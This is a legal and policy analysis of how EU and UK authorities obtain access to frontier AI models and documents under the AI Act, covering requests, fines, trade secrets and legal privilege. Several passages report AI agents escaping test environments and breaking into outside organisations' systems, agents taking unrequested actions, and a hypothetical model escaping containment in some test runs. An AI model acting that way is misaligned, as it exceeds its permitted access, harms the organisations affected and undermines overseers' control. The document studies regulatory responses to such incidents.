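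Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and said it could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company limited access to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could try Mythos directly, but EU authorities could not.

George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI also began contacting member states. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission welcomed the offer but had not decided who would use the model. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, named the AI Office, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's digital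 department as possible recipients. He gave no details of how they would keep the access secure.

By then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access. Regnier avoided a question about whether the Commission had requested access, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had refused a request. Anthropic did decline to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, citing short notice. In May, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission, calling for ENISA to get access to the model.

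Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), published on 1 June, reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing as the first EU agency with access to the model.

At that point ENISA still could not use the model. A source close to the matter told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides had to agree terms and find a secure way to provide access. They were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The delay after June was not necessarily Anthropic's fault, because an agency that accepts a dangerous model has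 to be able to protect it and may not want the developer to see how the agency uses it.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts the delay at five months from Anthropic's first announcement, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts it at three months from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber.

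Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos 5 but not to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, and a version with different safeguards could produce different results.

The power to require access to a model is in Article 92 of the AI Act. The Next Web wrongly credits Article 55 when it describes ENISA's access to Mythos as an early example of the Act at work. The Commission attributed the access to "constructive collaboration". It has not said whether political pressure or its new powers influenced Anthropic, so the case is weak evidence for either explanation.

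Access to a model is also different from access to documents. ENISA can learn how well Mythos attacks a network by running it, but not why Anthropic judged the risk acceptable. That explanation belongs in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office.

The company's consent may be even more important for Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic released the model, it said that only a set of US organisations could use it. Under Article 3 of the Act, a company makes a model available on the EU market when it supplies the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A model that no one in the EU can use would seem to fall outside that definition, and the Commission would then have a much weaker basis for demanding anything about it.

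### How Britain's AI Security Institute lost early access

The UK has relied on consent for longer than the EU. It set up its institute in November 2023, and leading developers have since let the institute test models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute cannot compel a company to share a model without new legislation.

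The arrangement first failed in early September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra that same week.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic appeared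 to have complied. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

A US official said the administration had followed this policy with every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of Astra, unless US agencies had already finished their own review.

The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, and the British government confirmed the next day that testing would continue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted longer for Anthropic's models, since Mythos 5.1 had come out about three weeks before the first report.

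The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The episode shows that the developers' consent may not be enough, because their home government can also object. It does not show that the developers had turned against the institute. The US government had already temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos that summer. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described a similar shift of control in July. ENISA's access could be vulnerable in the same way. A legal power would give the EU a stronger claim, but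 an American company could still have to choose between a European demand and an American request.

### How far regulators should rely on consent

Speed is the clearest advantage of voluntary sharing. The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 only after consulting the AI Board, and only if its document requests produced insufficient information or it is investigating a systemic risk. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines. A company that shares voluntarily can make these steps unnecessary, as OpenAI did with Astra.

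Voluntary talks may also be more candid than formal answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that a provider can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, so lawyers are likely to check every sentence. An engineer in an informal meeting may be readier to admit that a test was inconclusive. The company can also raise problems that officials neither knew about nor suspected, which a formal request would not cover. This help matters because the AI Office's safety unit is small. In June 2026, just over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked there, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

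The main weakness is that the provider chooses what to share. It can pick the model version, who may use it and when. In a briefing, it can present only the evaluations that went well, and officials may have no way of noticing. The Code reduces this problem for signatories by listing what a Model Report must contain, but nothing similar applies to meetings or offers of early access.

A provider can also withdraw its agreement by leaving the Code or ending an early-access arrangement before the next model. An authority that relies on a provider for future access might hesitate to criticise it, although the British institute has publicly reported cases of AI agents taking actions that no one had asked for. Providers take a risk as well, because someone can later request public access to a document they volunteered.

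These weaknesses are more serious for a regulator than for a research institute. The British institute can do useful work on whichever models it receives, but the AI Office has to apply the same law to companies that would rather not cooperate. The Commission's plan to start with dialogue and keep its formal powers in reserve therefore seems sensible. It is still unclear whether those powers make companies volunteer access sooner. OpenAI offered access months before the powers took effect, and ENISA got access to Mythos more than five weeks after they took effect.

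## What regulators can demand: formal requests for documents

When a provider does not volunteer documents about a general-purpose model, the Commission can demand them under Article 91 of the Act, along with answers to written questions. It first used this power in August 2026, and in the autumn it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

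### What the Commission can ask for

Under Article 91(1), the Commission can request the documentation that a provider draws up under Articles 53 and 55, including the technical documentation. It can also request any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

The power to request additional information is much broader than the power to request existing documents. It lets officials ask about things the provider has never written down, such as why it stopped testing on a particular day or how many employees can copy the model's weights. The provider then has to write an answer, not just search its files. The Commission can also ask a company that hasn't signed the Code for the test results that would have gone into a Model Report.

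Officials have to connect each item to the company's compliance with the Act. They could not use Article 91 to collect material for the EU's industrial policy, for example. Article 78 also limits authorities to data they strictly need.

Article 91 applies only to the model's provider, not to the cloud company that hosts the model, the laboratory that tested it or the customers who use it. The Commission can get a laboratory's report from the provider if it is in the provider's files, but needs the laboratory's cooperation or some other legal basis to get notes the laboratory never shared.

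The Commission can send a request on its own initiative. As Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended law shows, several others can prompt it to do so:

| Who can prompt a request | What they have to show |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel, for its own work | Access to the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks |
| Scientific panel, through a formal alert | Reasons to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the test for systemic risk |
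| National market surveillance authority | The Commission's help is necessary and proportionate for the authority's tasks |
| Company that builds on the model | A reasoned complaint with the facts and the rules the provider may have broken |

The Commission usually decides whether to act when another body asks it to request a document, so the scientific panel can't obtain one without the Commission's agreement. The Commission has a stricter duty to help a national authority whose investigation of a high-risk system has stalled for lack of information about the underlying model.

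### What a request must contain

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

In the earlier example, a company's Model Report describes only the last of three rounds of safeguard tests. The AI Office could ask about all three with a request along these lines:

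| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 91(1) of the AI Act |
| Purpose | To assess whether the company evaluated its model and reduced systemic risks as Article 55 requires |
| Information | The dates, methods, model versions and results of all three rounds, and the reason for changing the method after the second |
| Deadline | 15 working days |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |

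The 15 days are only an example, because the Act sets no minimum or maximum. Under the procedural regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, officials setting a deadline must weigh the relevant facts and everyone's interests, including the need for a quick investigation. The time starts on the next working day. A provider can ask for an extension, but it must do so before the deadline passes and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay could harm its investigation.

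Providers are not guaranteed a minimum time to answer a document request, so in an emergency the Commission could presumably ask for an answer within days. By contrast, a company that faces a fine gets at least 21 days to comment on the Commission's preliminary findings.

The Commission can send a request under Article 91 without suspecting a breach, and before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It may, for example, be checking how a whole group of providers handles the same problem.

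### Who has to answer, and how

The provider or its representative must supply the information. If the provider is a company, the people authorised to represent it by law or by its own statutes must do this. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for the reply, and the Commission can hold it to account even if the lawyers made the mistake.

The procedural regulation also requires companies to send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, a type that EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The Commission counts a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, so if a company uploads its reply on a Friday evening and the acknowledgement comes on Monday, the official date is Monday. Fining a company for that delay would be harsh, but a cautious provider will avoid waiting until the last evening to submit.

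The Commission treats a document as not received if it cannot open the file or verify the signature, or if the file contains malware. It must then tell the sender without undue delay and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. The malware rule could cause trouble especially for safety documents, because a provider that has tested a model's hacking abilities may hold working attack code that the model wrote, and officials may want to see it. The provider and the Commission would need to agree on a safe way to transfer the code.

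Registered mail is available only in exceptional cases, when digital delivery is impossible or extremely difficult. If registered mail also fails, the company can deliver the documents by hand.

### Does a provider have to answer a "simple request"?

The requests of August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. For AI systems, that phrase describes a request that the company may ignore, although any answer it gives must be correct. The AI Office can compel an answer about a system only by formal decision. A model provider that received one of the August requests might reasonably have wondered whether it could ignore it.

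Under Article 91, a provider that receives a request for documents "shall supply the information requested". The article does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request.

The 2026 amendment supports this reading. It introduced the voluntary kind of simple request in the new Article 75a, which applies only to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Legislators could have given model providers the same choice then but did not. The European Commission's *Article 91*, an online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no part of that article as new or amended.

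The best counterargument comes from competition law. Regulation 1/2003, which governs the Commission's cartel investigations, also contains the phrase "shall supply the information requested", yet companies are free to ignore a simple request under it. The phrase alone therefore doesn't settle the matter. But that regulation lets the Commission fine a company for not replying only if the Commission asked by formal decision. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such restriction, and this difference seems decisive.

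A provider could also point out that Article 91 requires the Commission to warn about fines for bad answers but not about fines for giving no answer. If a letter mentioned only the fines for bad answers, a provider that ignored it could claim it had no fair warning. The Commission can easily avoid this argument by mentioning both. A provider would have a stronger defence if the letter itself stated that a reply was optional, as letters about AI systems must, but the title alone would hardly be enough.

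Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that companies are legally required to supply what the Commission formally requests, and that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

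Article 101 does not require that second request. The Commission may prefer to send one, and doing so would make a later fine easier to defend. A provider that misses the first deadline will probably get another chance, but it has already failed to comply.

The lack of two separate forms creates some uncertainty about when a company can go to court. When the AI Office demands information about an AI system by decision, it must tell the company that it can ask the Court of Justice to review that decision. Article 91 contains no such requirement. A model provider can challenge a fine, but it is less clear whether it can challenge the request before being fined. Since the request creates a duty to answer, the EU courts might well accept such a challenge.

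### What a late, wrong or incomplete answer can cost

The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request or for sending an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
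| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |

For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine stays at €15 million. That is 7.5% of turnover for the company in the last row, and more than the turnover of many start-ups. Small companies get a lower maximum when they break the rules on AI systems, but Article 101 doesn't lower it for small providers of models.

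The maximum fine for a misleading answer can be much higher when the answer is about a model than when it is about an AI system. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million that misleads the AI Office, the maximum is €15 million for a model, compared with 1% of turnover, or €20,000, for an AI system. The Commission would be unlikely to impose a fine near €15 million, because fines must be proportionate and it has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

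The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that made an honest mistake after checking its figures carefully should not be fined. A company could probably be fined for letting its sales team answer a technical question about security.

The Commission can fine a provider for a bad answer whether or not its model is dangerous. A provider that met every safety duty in Article 55 could still be fined for misleading the Commission about one of them. Neglecting that duty would be a separate infringement.

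Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider can submit up to 50 pages of written observations, plus annexes with evidence. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but each new request for documents about the same conduct, or invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. Suppose a provider sends a misleading answer on 1 October 2026. The Commission normally has until 1 October 2031 to fine it. If the Commission asks for more documents about the matter on 1 October 2030, the deadline moves to 1 October 2035. Further requests can extend the deadline to 1 October 2036 at the latest, ten years after the misleading answer, unless a court case suspends the time limit.

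The Commission seems unable to impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until a company complies with a decision, on a model provider that ignores a request. It can impose them for AI systems. For models, Article 101 mentions such payments when it explains how to set amounts, but it grants only the power to impose fines. A very rich company could therefore stay silent because it prefers a single fine, perhaps years later, to revealing a damaging document now. This would be a considerable risk, since the Commission could send a new request and treat a second refusal as a further breach. The Commission could also ask for access to the model.

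### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. It sent questions about safety and questions about copyright to different groups of companies.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. She did not name the companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they had received any questions. She said the Commission left out some providers because it had already been in very close dialogue with them for months. Companies that talked to the AI Office early may have avoided a formal request, at least in that round.

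According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

- how the companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

She gave a little more detail in a speech to the scientific panel on 9 October. According to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the security questions also covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

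A company that has signed the Code should already have described much of this in its Model Report. But a Model Report covers one model at one point in time, while a request can cover practices across the company. Officials can also ask for evidence. If the company reported that outside evaluators had enough time, for example, officials can ask for the dates on which each evaluator started and finished.

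The Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training content and developers that had not answered its informal questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the companies receiving requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The figure of more than 30 companies may exaggerate the scale of the safety checks, because Euractiv reports it only for the copyright questions.

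According to Mätzler, the AI Office adapted its questions to the recipient, asking providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55 as well. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have finished their preparations. These include checking whether their model poses systemic risk, writing the documentation and, where necessary, appointing a representative in the EU. Mätzler represents providers, so he has seen the process from their side, but he also has a commercial interest in their taking it seriously.

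### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In both cases, the agents were supposed to stay inside a test environment.

The two companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) shows that the Commission had asked both companies for information by 9 October. The Commission has since confirmed that it sent the requests, but only Euronews reports that the voluntary documents were insufficient.

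If that claim is right, the case shows what a formal request adds to cooperation. Under Article 91, the AI Office writes the questions, and the company risks a fine if it leaves something out.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

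In November the Commission asked for further information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, a spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

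The question about the number of incidents is probably the most important of these. Outsiders cannot tell whether the incidents that the companies publicly disclosed were the only ones, and gaps in the reporting rules make this worse. The Commission can uncover unreported cases by asking directly under Article 91, as long as it can link them to a duty under the Act.

#### The research exemption

That link is open to dispute. Both incidents happened during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before release. But the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

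The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase normally refers to a planned trial, so it fits an accidental escape poorly, even though the agents did end up in real computer systems.

The exemption would give the companies a better defence against a fine for the incidents than against the Commission's questions about them. Both companies have models on the EU market and must assess the risks of those models. If an agent escaped because of a weakness that released models share, the Commission has good reason to ask about it. Questions about an experimental model that has nothing in common with any released product would be harder to justify.

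#### What happened to the replies

Both companies replied, but their answers are not public. On 4 December, Bloomberg quoted a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies".

Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings as early as December, although the decision could slip to January. The Commission could open proceedings even if it accepted all the companies' answers as true and complete, because it could still conclude from them that a company had failed to control its risks. If it found an answer misleading, that would be a separate ground for a fine.

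Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, call on the EU to follow the requests with the full range of its powers where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter.

### Why requests and replies fail

A request can fail because it is too vague. If the AI Office asks a company to "describe its safety practices", the company can send its system card, a public document describing a model's tests and known risks. The AI Office would struggle to call this incomplete. If it instead asks how many times an agent tried to leave its test environment between March and June, the company will find it much harder to answer with a published document.

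A very broad request, such as one for every internal message about safety, could produce millions of pages, most of them irrelevant. The provider could object that the Commission doesn't need them all, and the AI Office would have to read them. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

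The Commission must also state its legal basis and clearly explain the purpose of its request. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission demand for information from the cement company HeidelbergCement because the stated reasons were too brief and vague to show why the Commission needed the answers. That was a competition case, but judges would probably expect similar clarity under the AI Act. The risk of annulment is greatest for questions about unreleased models, so the Commission should explain which duty the answers would help it check. For example, "to assess whether the provider has updated its risk assessment for its released models" would be a much better explanation than "to follow up on recent incidents".

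An impossible deadline can also undermine a request. If the Commission gave a company five days to review a year of agent logs, the company would probably miss some incidents, and the Commission would struggle to show that the company had been negligent. The company's position would be stronger if it had asked for more time before the deadline and sent whatever was ready. Under the procedural regulation, a company can't get an extension if it waits until after the deadline to ask.

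The most obvious way for a provider to fail is to answer a specific question with general material. If the AI Office asks for the results of each test run and the provider sends the average from its system card, the answer is incomplete even if the average is correct, because it could hide a few runs in which the model behaved dangerously. Statements such as "we follow industry best practice" are also too general. Insufficient answers help to justify an evaluation of the model under Article 92, so a provider that withholds detail to avoid scrutiny may face more of it.

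A company that repeatedly gives incomplete answers can face a separate case over them. In an investigation under other EU rules, the Commission took the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had failed to comply with several requests for information. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the requests covered the management of Temu's EU business, its IT systems and certain business records. The Commission considered that Temu might have obstructed the investigation.

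Answers can also go out of date. Article 91 does not explicitly require a company to correct or update a reply after sending it. If the company changes its security arrangements a month later, or discovers another incident, the AI Office may have to send a new request to find out. The AI Office can reduce this problem by asking the company to state the date up to which each answer is accurate.

False answers are harder to deal with, because officials have to notice them before they can impose a fine. The open letter to EU leaders points out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Officials can make claims easier to verify by requesting material that is difficult to invent consistently, such as dated logs, earlier drafts and the names of the people who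 approved a decision. They can then compare this material with the Model Report and with accounts from whistleblowers or outside evaluators.

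## The grounds on which a developer may refuse, narrow or redact

Article 91 does not list reasons for refusing a request. A provider that wants to withhold something has to find its reason elsewhere, for example in Article 78, the limits of the Act's scope or the rights that EU courts protect. It also has to decide whether to withhold a document before any court has ruled on its objection. If it does withhold the document and the objection later fails, the Commission can fine it for not replying fully.

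The EU courts do not seem to have ruled yet on a developer's objection to a document request under the AI Act. The best guide is competition law, where companies have resisted the Commission's requests for decades. Judges would probably start from those cases, though they may not apply every rule from them.

### Is the information "strictly necessary"?

Article 78 allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and for exercising their powers. A provider can cite this rule to contest a request that goes well beyond its stated purpose. For example, if the AI Office wants to know whether outside testers had enough time, it needs their start and finish dates, not every message they sent.

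The Commission, not the provider, decides which documents it needs, subject to review by judges. The Court of Justice set out this rule in *AM & S*, a 1982 competition case. In later competition cases, the EU courts asked whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it sent the request, that the document would help its investigation. The Commission can easily meet that test. A provider could argue that judges should review requests under the AI Act more strictly, because Article 78 requires information to be "strictly necessary", whereas competition law requires it only to be "necessary". This argument is fair, but it seems more likely to narrow a request than to defeat it.

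The objection that a document is not necessary is even weaker for documents that the Act itself requires, such as the technical documentation. In Article 91, the word "necessary" applies only to additional information. When legislators made providers write the required documents, they decided that the AI Office might need them.

#### Why the rule mentions systems but not models

The necessity rule refers to the risk posed by "AI systems", although the Act treats models separately. This is probably because the Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems, and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. They seem not to have adjusted the rule's wording.

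The most natural reading is that the strict test applies to models too, because the rule also covers data that authorities need "for the exercise of their powers", and requesting documents about models is one of those powers. A provider could argue that the AI Office may not request data about a model at all, because such data can never be necessary for assessing a system. That can't be right, because it would leave Article 91 with no use. The Commission could argue that only the milder wording of Article 91 protects model providers. This is more plausible, but it doesn't account for the rule's reference to authorities' powers.

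The European Commission's procedural regulation slightly supports this reading, because it applies the same paragraph of Article 78 to outside experts who evaluate general-purpose models. But that paragraph also contains rules on cybersecurity and deletion, which may be why the Commission applied it.

Whether Article 78(2) applies may make little practical difference. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so the Commission can't demand far more than it needs from a model provider either way.

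#### Narrowing a request

A provider will usually do better by proposing a narrower request than by refusing. It could offer test logs for the relevant three months, or suggest search terms that leave out irrelevant messages. It should explain why the narrower request would still answer the Commission's question.

In a competition case, the Commission demanded that Facebook hand over all documents matching certain search terms. Facebook objected that these would include employees' medical details and other private papers. In 2020 the president of the EU's General Court ordered a temporary compromise. Facebook had to put the sensitive personal documents in a separate virtual data room rather than decide alone which were irrelevant. A small number of Commission staff could examine them there, with Facebook's lawyers present, before adding any to the file.

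### Trade secrets

Developers cannot refuse to disclose a training method or safety filter to the regulator on the ground that it is a trade secret, even though they often have good reason to keep it from others. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) require authorities to protect the information they obtain, "including trade secrets", under Article 78. This rule would be pointless if developers could refuse to hand over trade secrets.

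Article 53 also treats regulators and customers differently. It expressly preserves a provider's right to protect trade secrets when giving information to companies that build on its model, but includes no such reservation in the duty to give technical documentation to the AI Office.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also leaves intact other laws that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to authorities in the public interest. It treats disclosure as lawful when EU law requires it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) therefore describes confidentiality under the Act as "reactive", meaning that it restricts what authorities may pass on but does not cancel the provider's duty to disclose.

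The best argument for refusing is that a leak can't be undone. SEP, a Dutch electricity company, made a version of this argument in the 1990s, when the Commission wanted to see its gas contract with the Norwegian supplier Statoil. SEP feared that the Commission would pass the contract to the Dutch authorities, and the Dutch state had a stake in Statoil's competitor Gasunie. The Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that SEP had to give the Commission the contract. But it also held that if a company has good reasons to object to such a transfer, the Commission must first issue a reasoned decision that the company can challenge in court.

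An AI developer with a similar worry should probably do the same. It can supply the design of its safety filter, mark it as a trade secret and explain which recipients would cause a problem. This also fits the Code better, which doesn't let signatories black out trade secrets in a Model Report.

#### Does Article 78 favour companies?

*Secrecy Without Oversight*, by Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that the Act gives companies too much room to obstruct regulators. Gauci thinks that authorities must meet a high standard to see information, while companies can claim secrecy with little evidence. Authorities would then have to go to court before they could do their work.

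This argument rests partly on a misreading of Article 78. Gauci treats "strictly necessary" as a limit on disclosure, but it limits what authorities may request. He also quotes a phrase about not hindering effective enforcement that does not appear in the Article. A model provider that refuses a valid request is already in breach, so the Commission can start proceedings without a judge's permission.

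Gauci's argument about delay is stronger. The Act sets no deadline for a provider to justify a claim of secrecy, and no procedure for settling the dispute quickly. A provider could mark every page as confidential and spend weeks negotiating over how to send them. Gauci proposes giving providers 30 days to substantiate their claims, after which the authority would automatically see the material in a secure setting. For general-purpose models, the Commission can already do something similar by setting a deadline in its request.

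Gauci, Margoni and King all draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a February 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested that the customer could not afford it. The customer asked how the check worked, and the credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, claimed that the answer would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, rather than simply withhold it. The authority or court would then weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

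The case concerned a person's rights under data protection law, so it does not directly govern requests from the AI Office. But the regulator saw the secret to decide whether the customer could see it, so the ruling would be an odd reason to keep the secret from the regulator.

Margoni and King would apply this approach more widely. Providers would have to substantiate their claims of secrecy, and an authority would decide each claim and record its reasons, which a court could review. Margoni and King are mainly concerned with what the public learns about training data. In a dispute over an Article 91 request, this kind of weighing should come after the AI Office has received the document, when it is deciding who else may read it.

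#### Claims that are too broad

A provider that labels everything a trade secret also weakens its better claims. Margoni and King cite an EU Intellectual Property Office survey of court decisions, which shows that judges routinely reject claims such as "all company information". Margoni and King doubt that a large collection of public web pages usually qualifies as a trade secret. A company's method for choosing those pages is more likely to qualify, as is a private set of medical images that experts have labelled.

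Red-team results are the findings of testers who attack a model to expose its weaknesses. The provider might mark the filter's design and the exact method of an unpublished attack as confidential in these results. It would struggle to justify that label for the number of tests or for a failure rate it has already published.

### Lawyers' advice and self-incrimination

Legal privilege, the right to keep a lawyer's advice confidential, is one of the few grounds on which a provider can withhold a whole document. *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege* (Madden) discusses it as a possible exception to the Commission's power to request documents from model providers. The Act has no express rule on privilege, but the Commission must respect fundamental rights whenever it applies EU law. A recital in the EU's 2026 amendment restates this duty for the AI Office's supervision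 of AI systems.

The basic rule comes from *AM & S*, in which the Court of Justice protected written communications between a company and its lawyer. The company must have sought the advice for its rights of defence, and the lawyer must be independent, meaning not employed by the company. The lawyer must also be entitled to practise in a member state. Advice from a California law firm may therefore not qualify, even if American courts would protect it.

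In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court confirmed that in-house lawyers do not count as independent. Commission inspectors had copied emails between a manager and a company lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. Akzo argued that this lawyer had to follow the same professional rules as any other member of the bar. The Court replied that, even under those rules, an employed lawyer depends on the employer economically and can't ignore its commercial strategy.

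#### An internal safety memo

Suppose a safety researcher writes a memo telling her manager that a model escaped from its test environment in 3 of 40 runs, and that she thinks releasing it would breach Article 55. She copies in the company's in-house lawyer and marks the memo "privileged".

The company would almost certainly have to supply this memo, because the researcher is not a lawyer, the lawyer is an employee, and the label has no effect on its own. If the manager then asks an independent law firm in Brussels for advice, the letter to the firm and the firm's reply are probably protected. The original memo isn't protected, even if the manager attaches it to the letter, because sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't protect it.

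A summary of the problem written for the law firm could be privileged. In an earlier ruling in the *Akzo* dispute, the General Court accepted that privilege can cover a preparatory document if the company wrote it exclusively to seek advice from an outside lawyer for its defence. The company has to prove this purpose. A routine test report would not qualify just because it later proved useful to the lawyers.

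It is less certain whether *AM & S* protects ordinary compliance advice given before any investigation, since the company sought that advice to comply with the law, not to defend itself. More recent cases support protecting it. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*, which Gauci mentions, the Court of Justice based the protection of lawyers' communications on the right to privacy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In a 2024 case from Luxembourg, the Court extended strong protection to legal advice in any field of law. A company therefore has a good case for withholding its Brussels lawyers' advice on Article 55.

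The developer still has to show that the advice qualifies for legal privilege. Under *AM & S*, a company must give the Commission enough information, such as the date, author, recipients and purpose, to check the claim without revealing the advice. If the Commission isn't satisfied, it can order the company to produce the document, and the company can ask the EU courts to review that order.

#### Questions that ask for a confession

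The company can't withhold the researcher's memo on the ground that it might help to prove that the company broke the law. In *Orkem* (1989), a case about a suspected plastics cartel, the Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and supply existing documents, even if the Commission can use the documents against it. But the Commission may not force the company to admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove.

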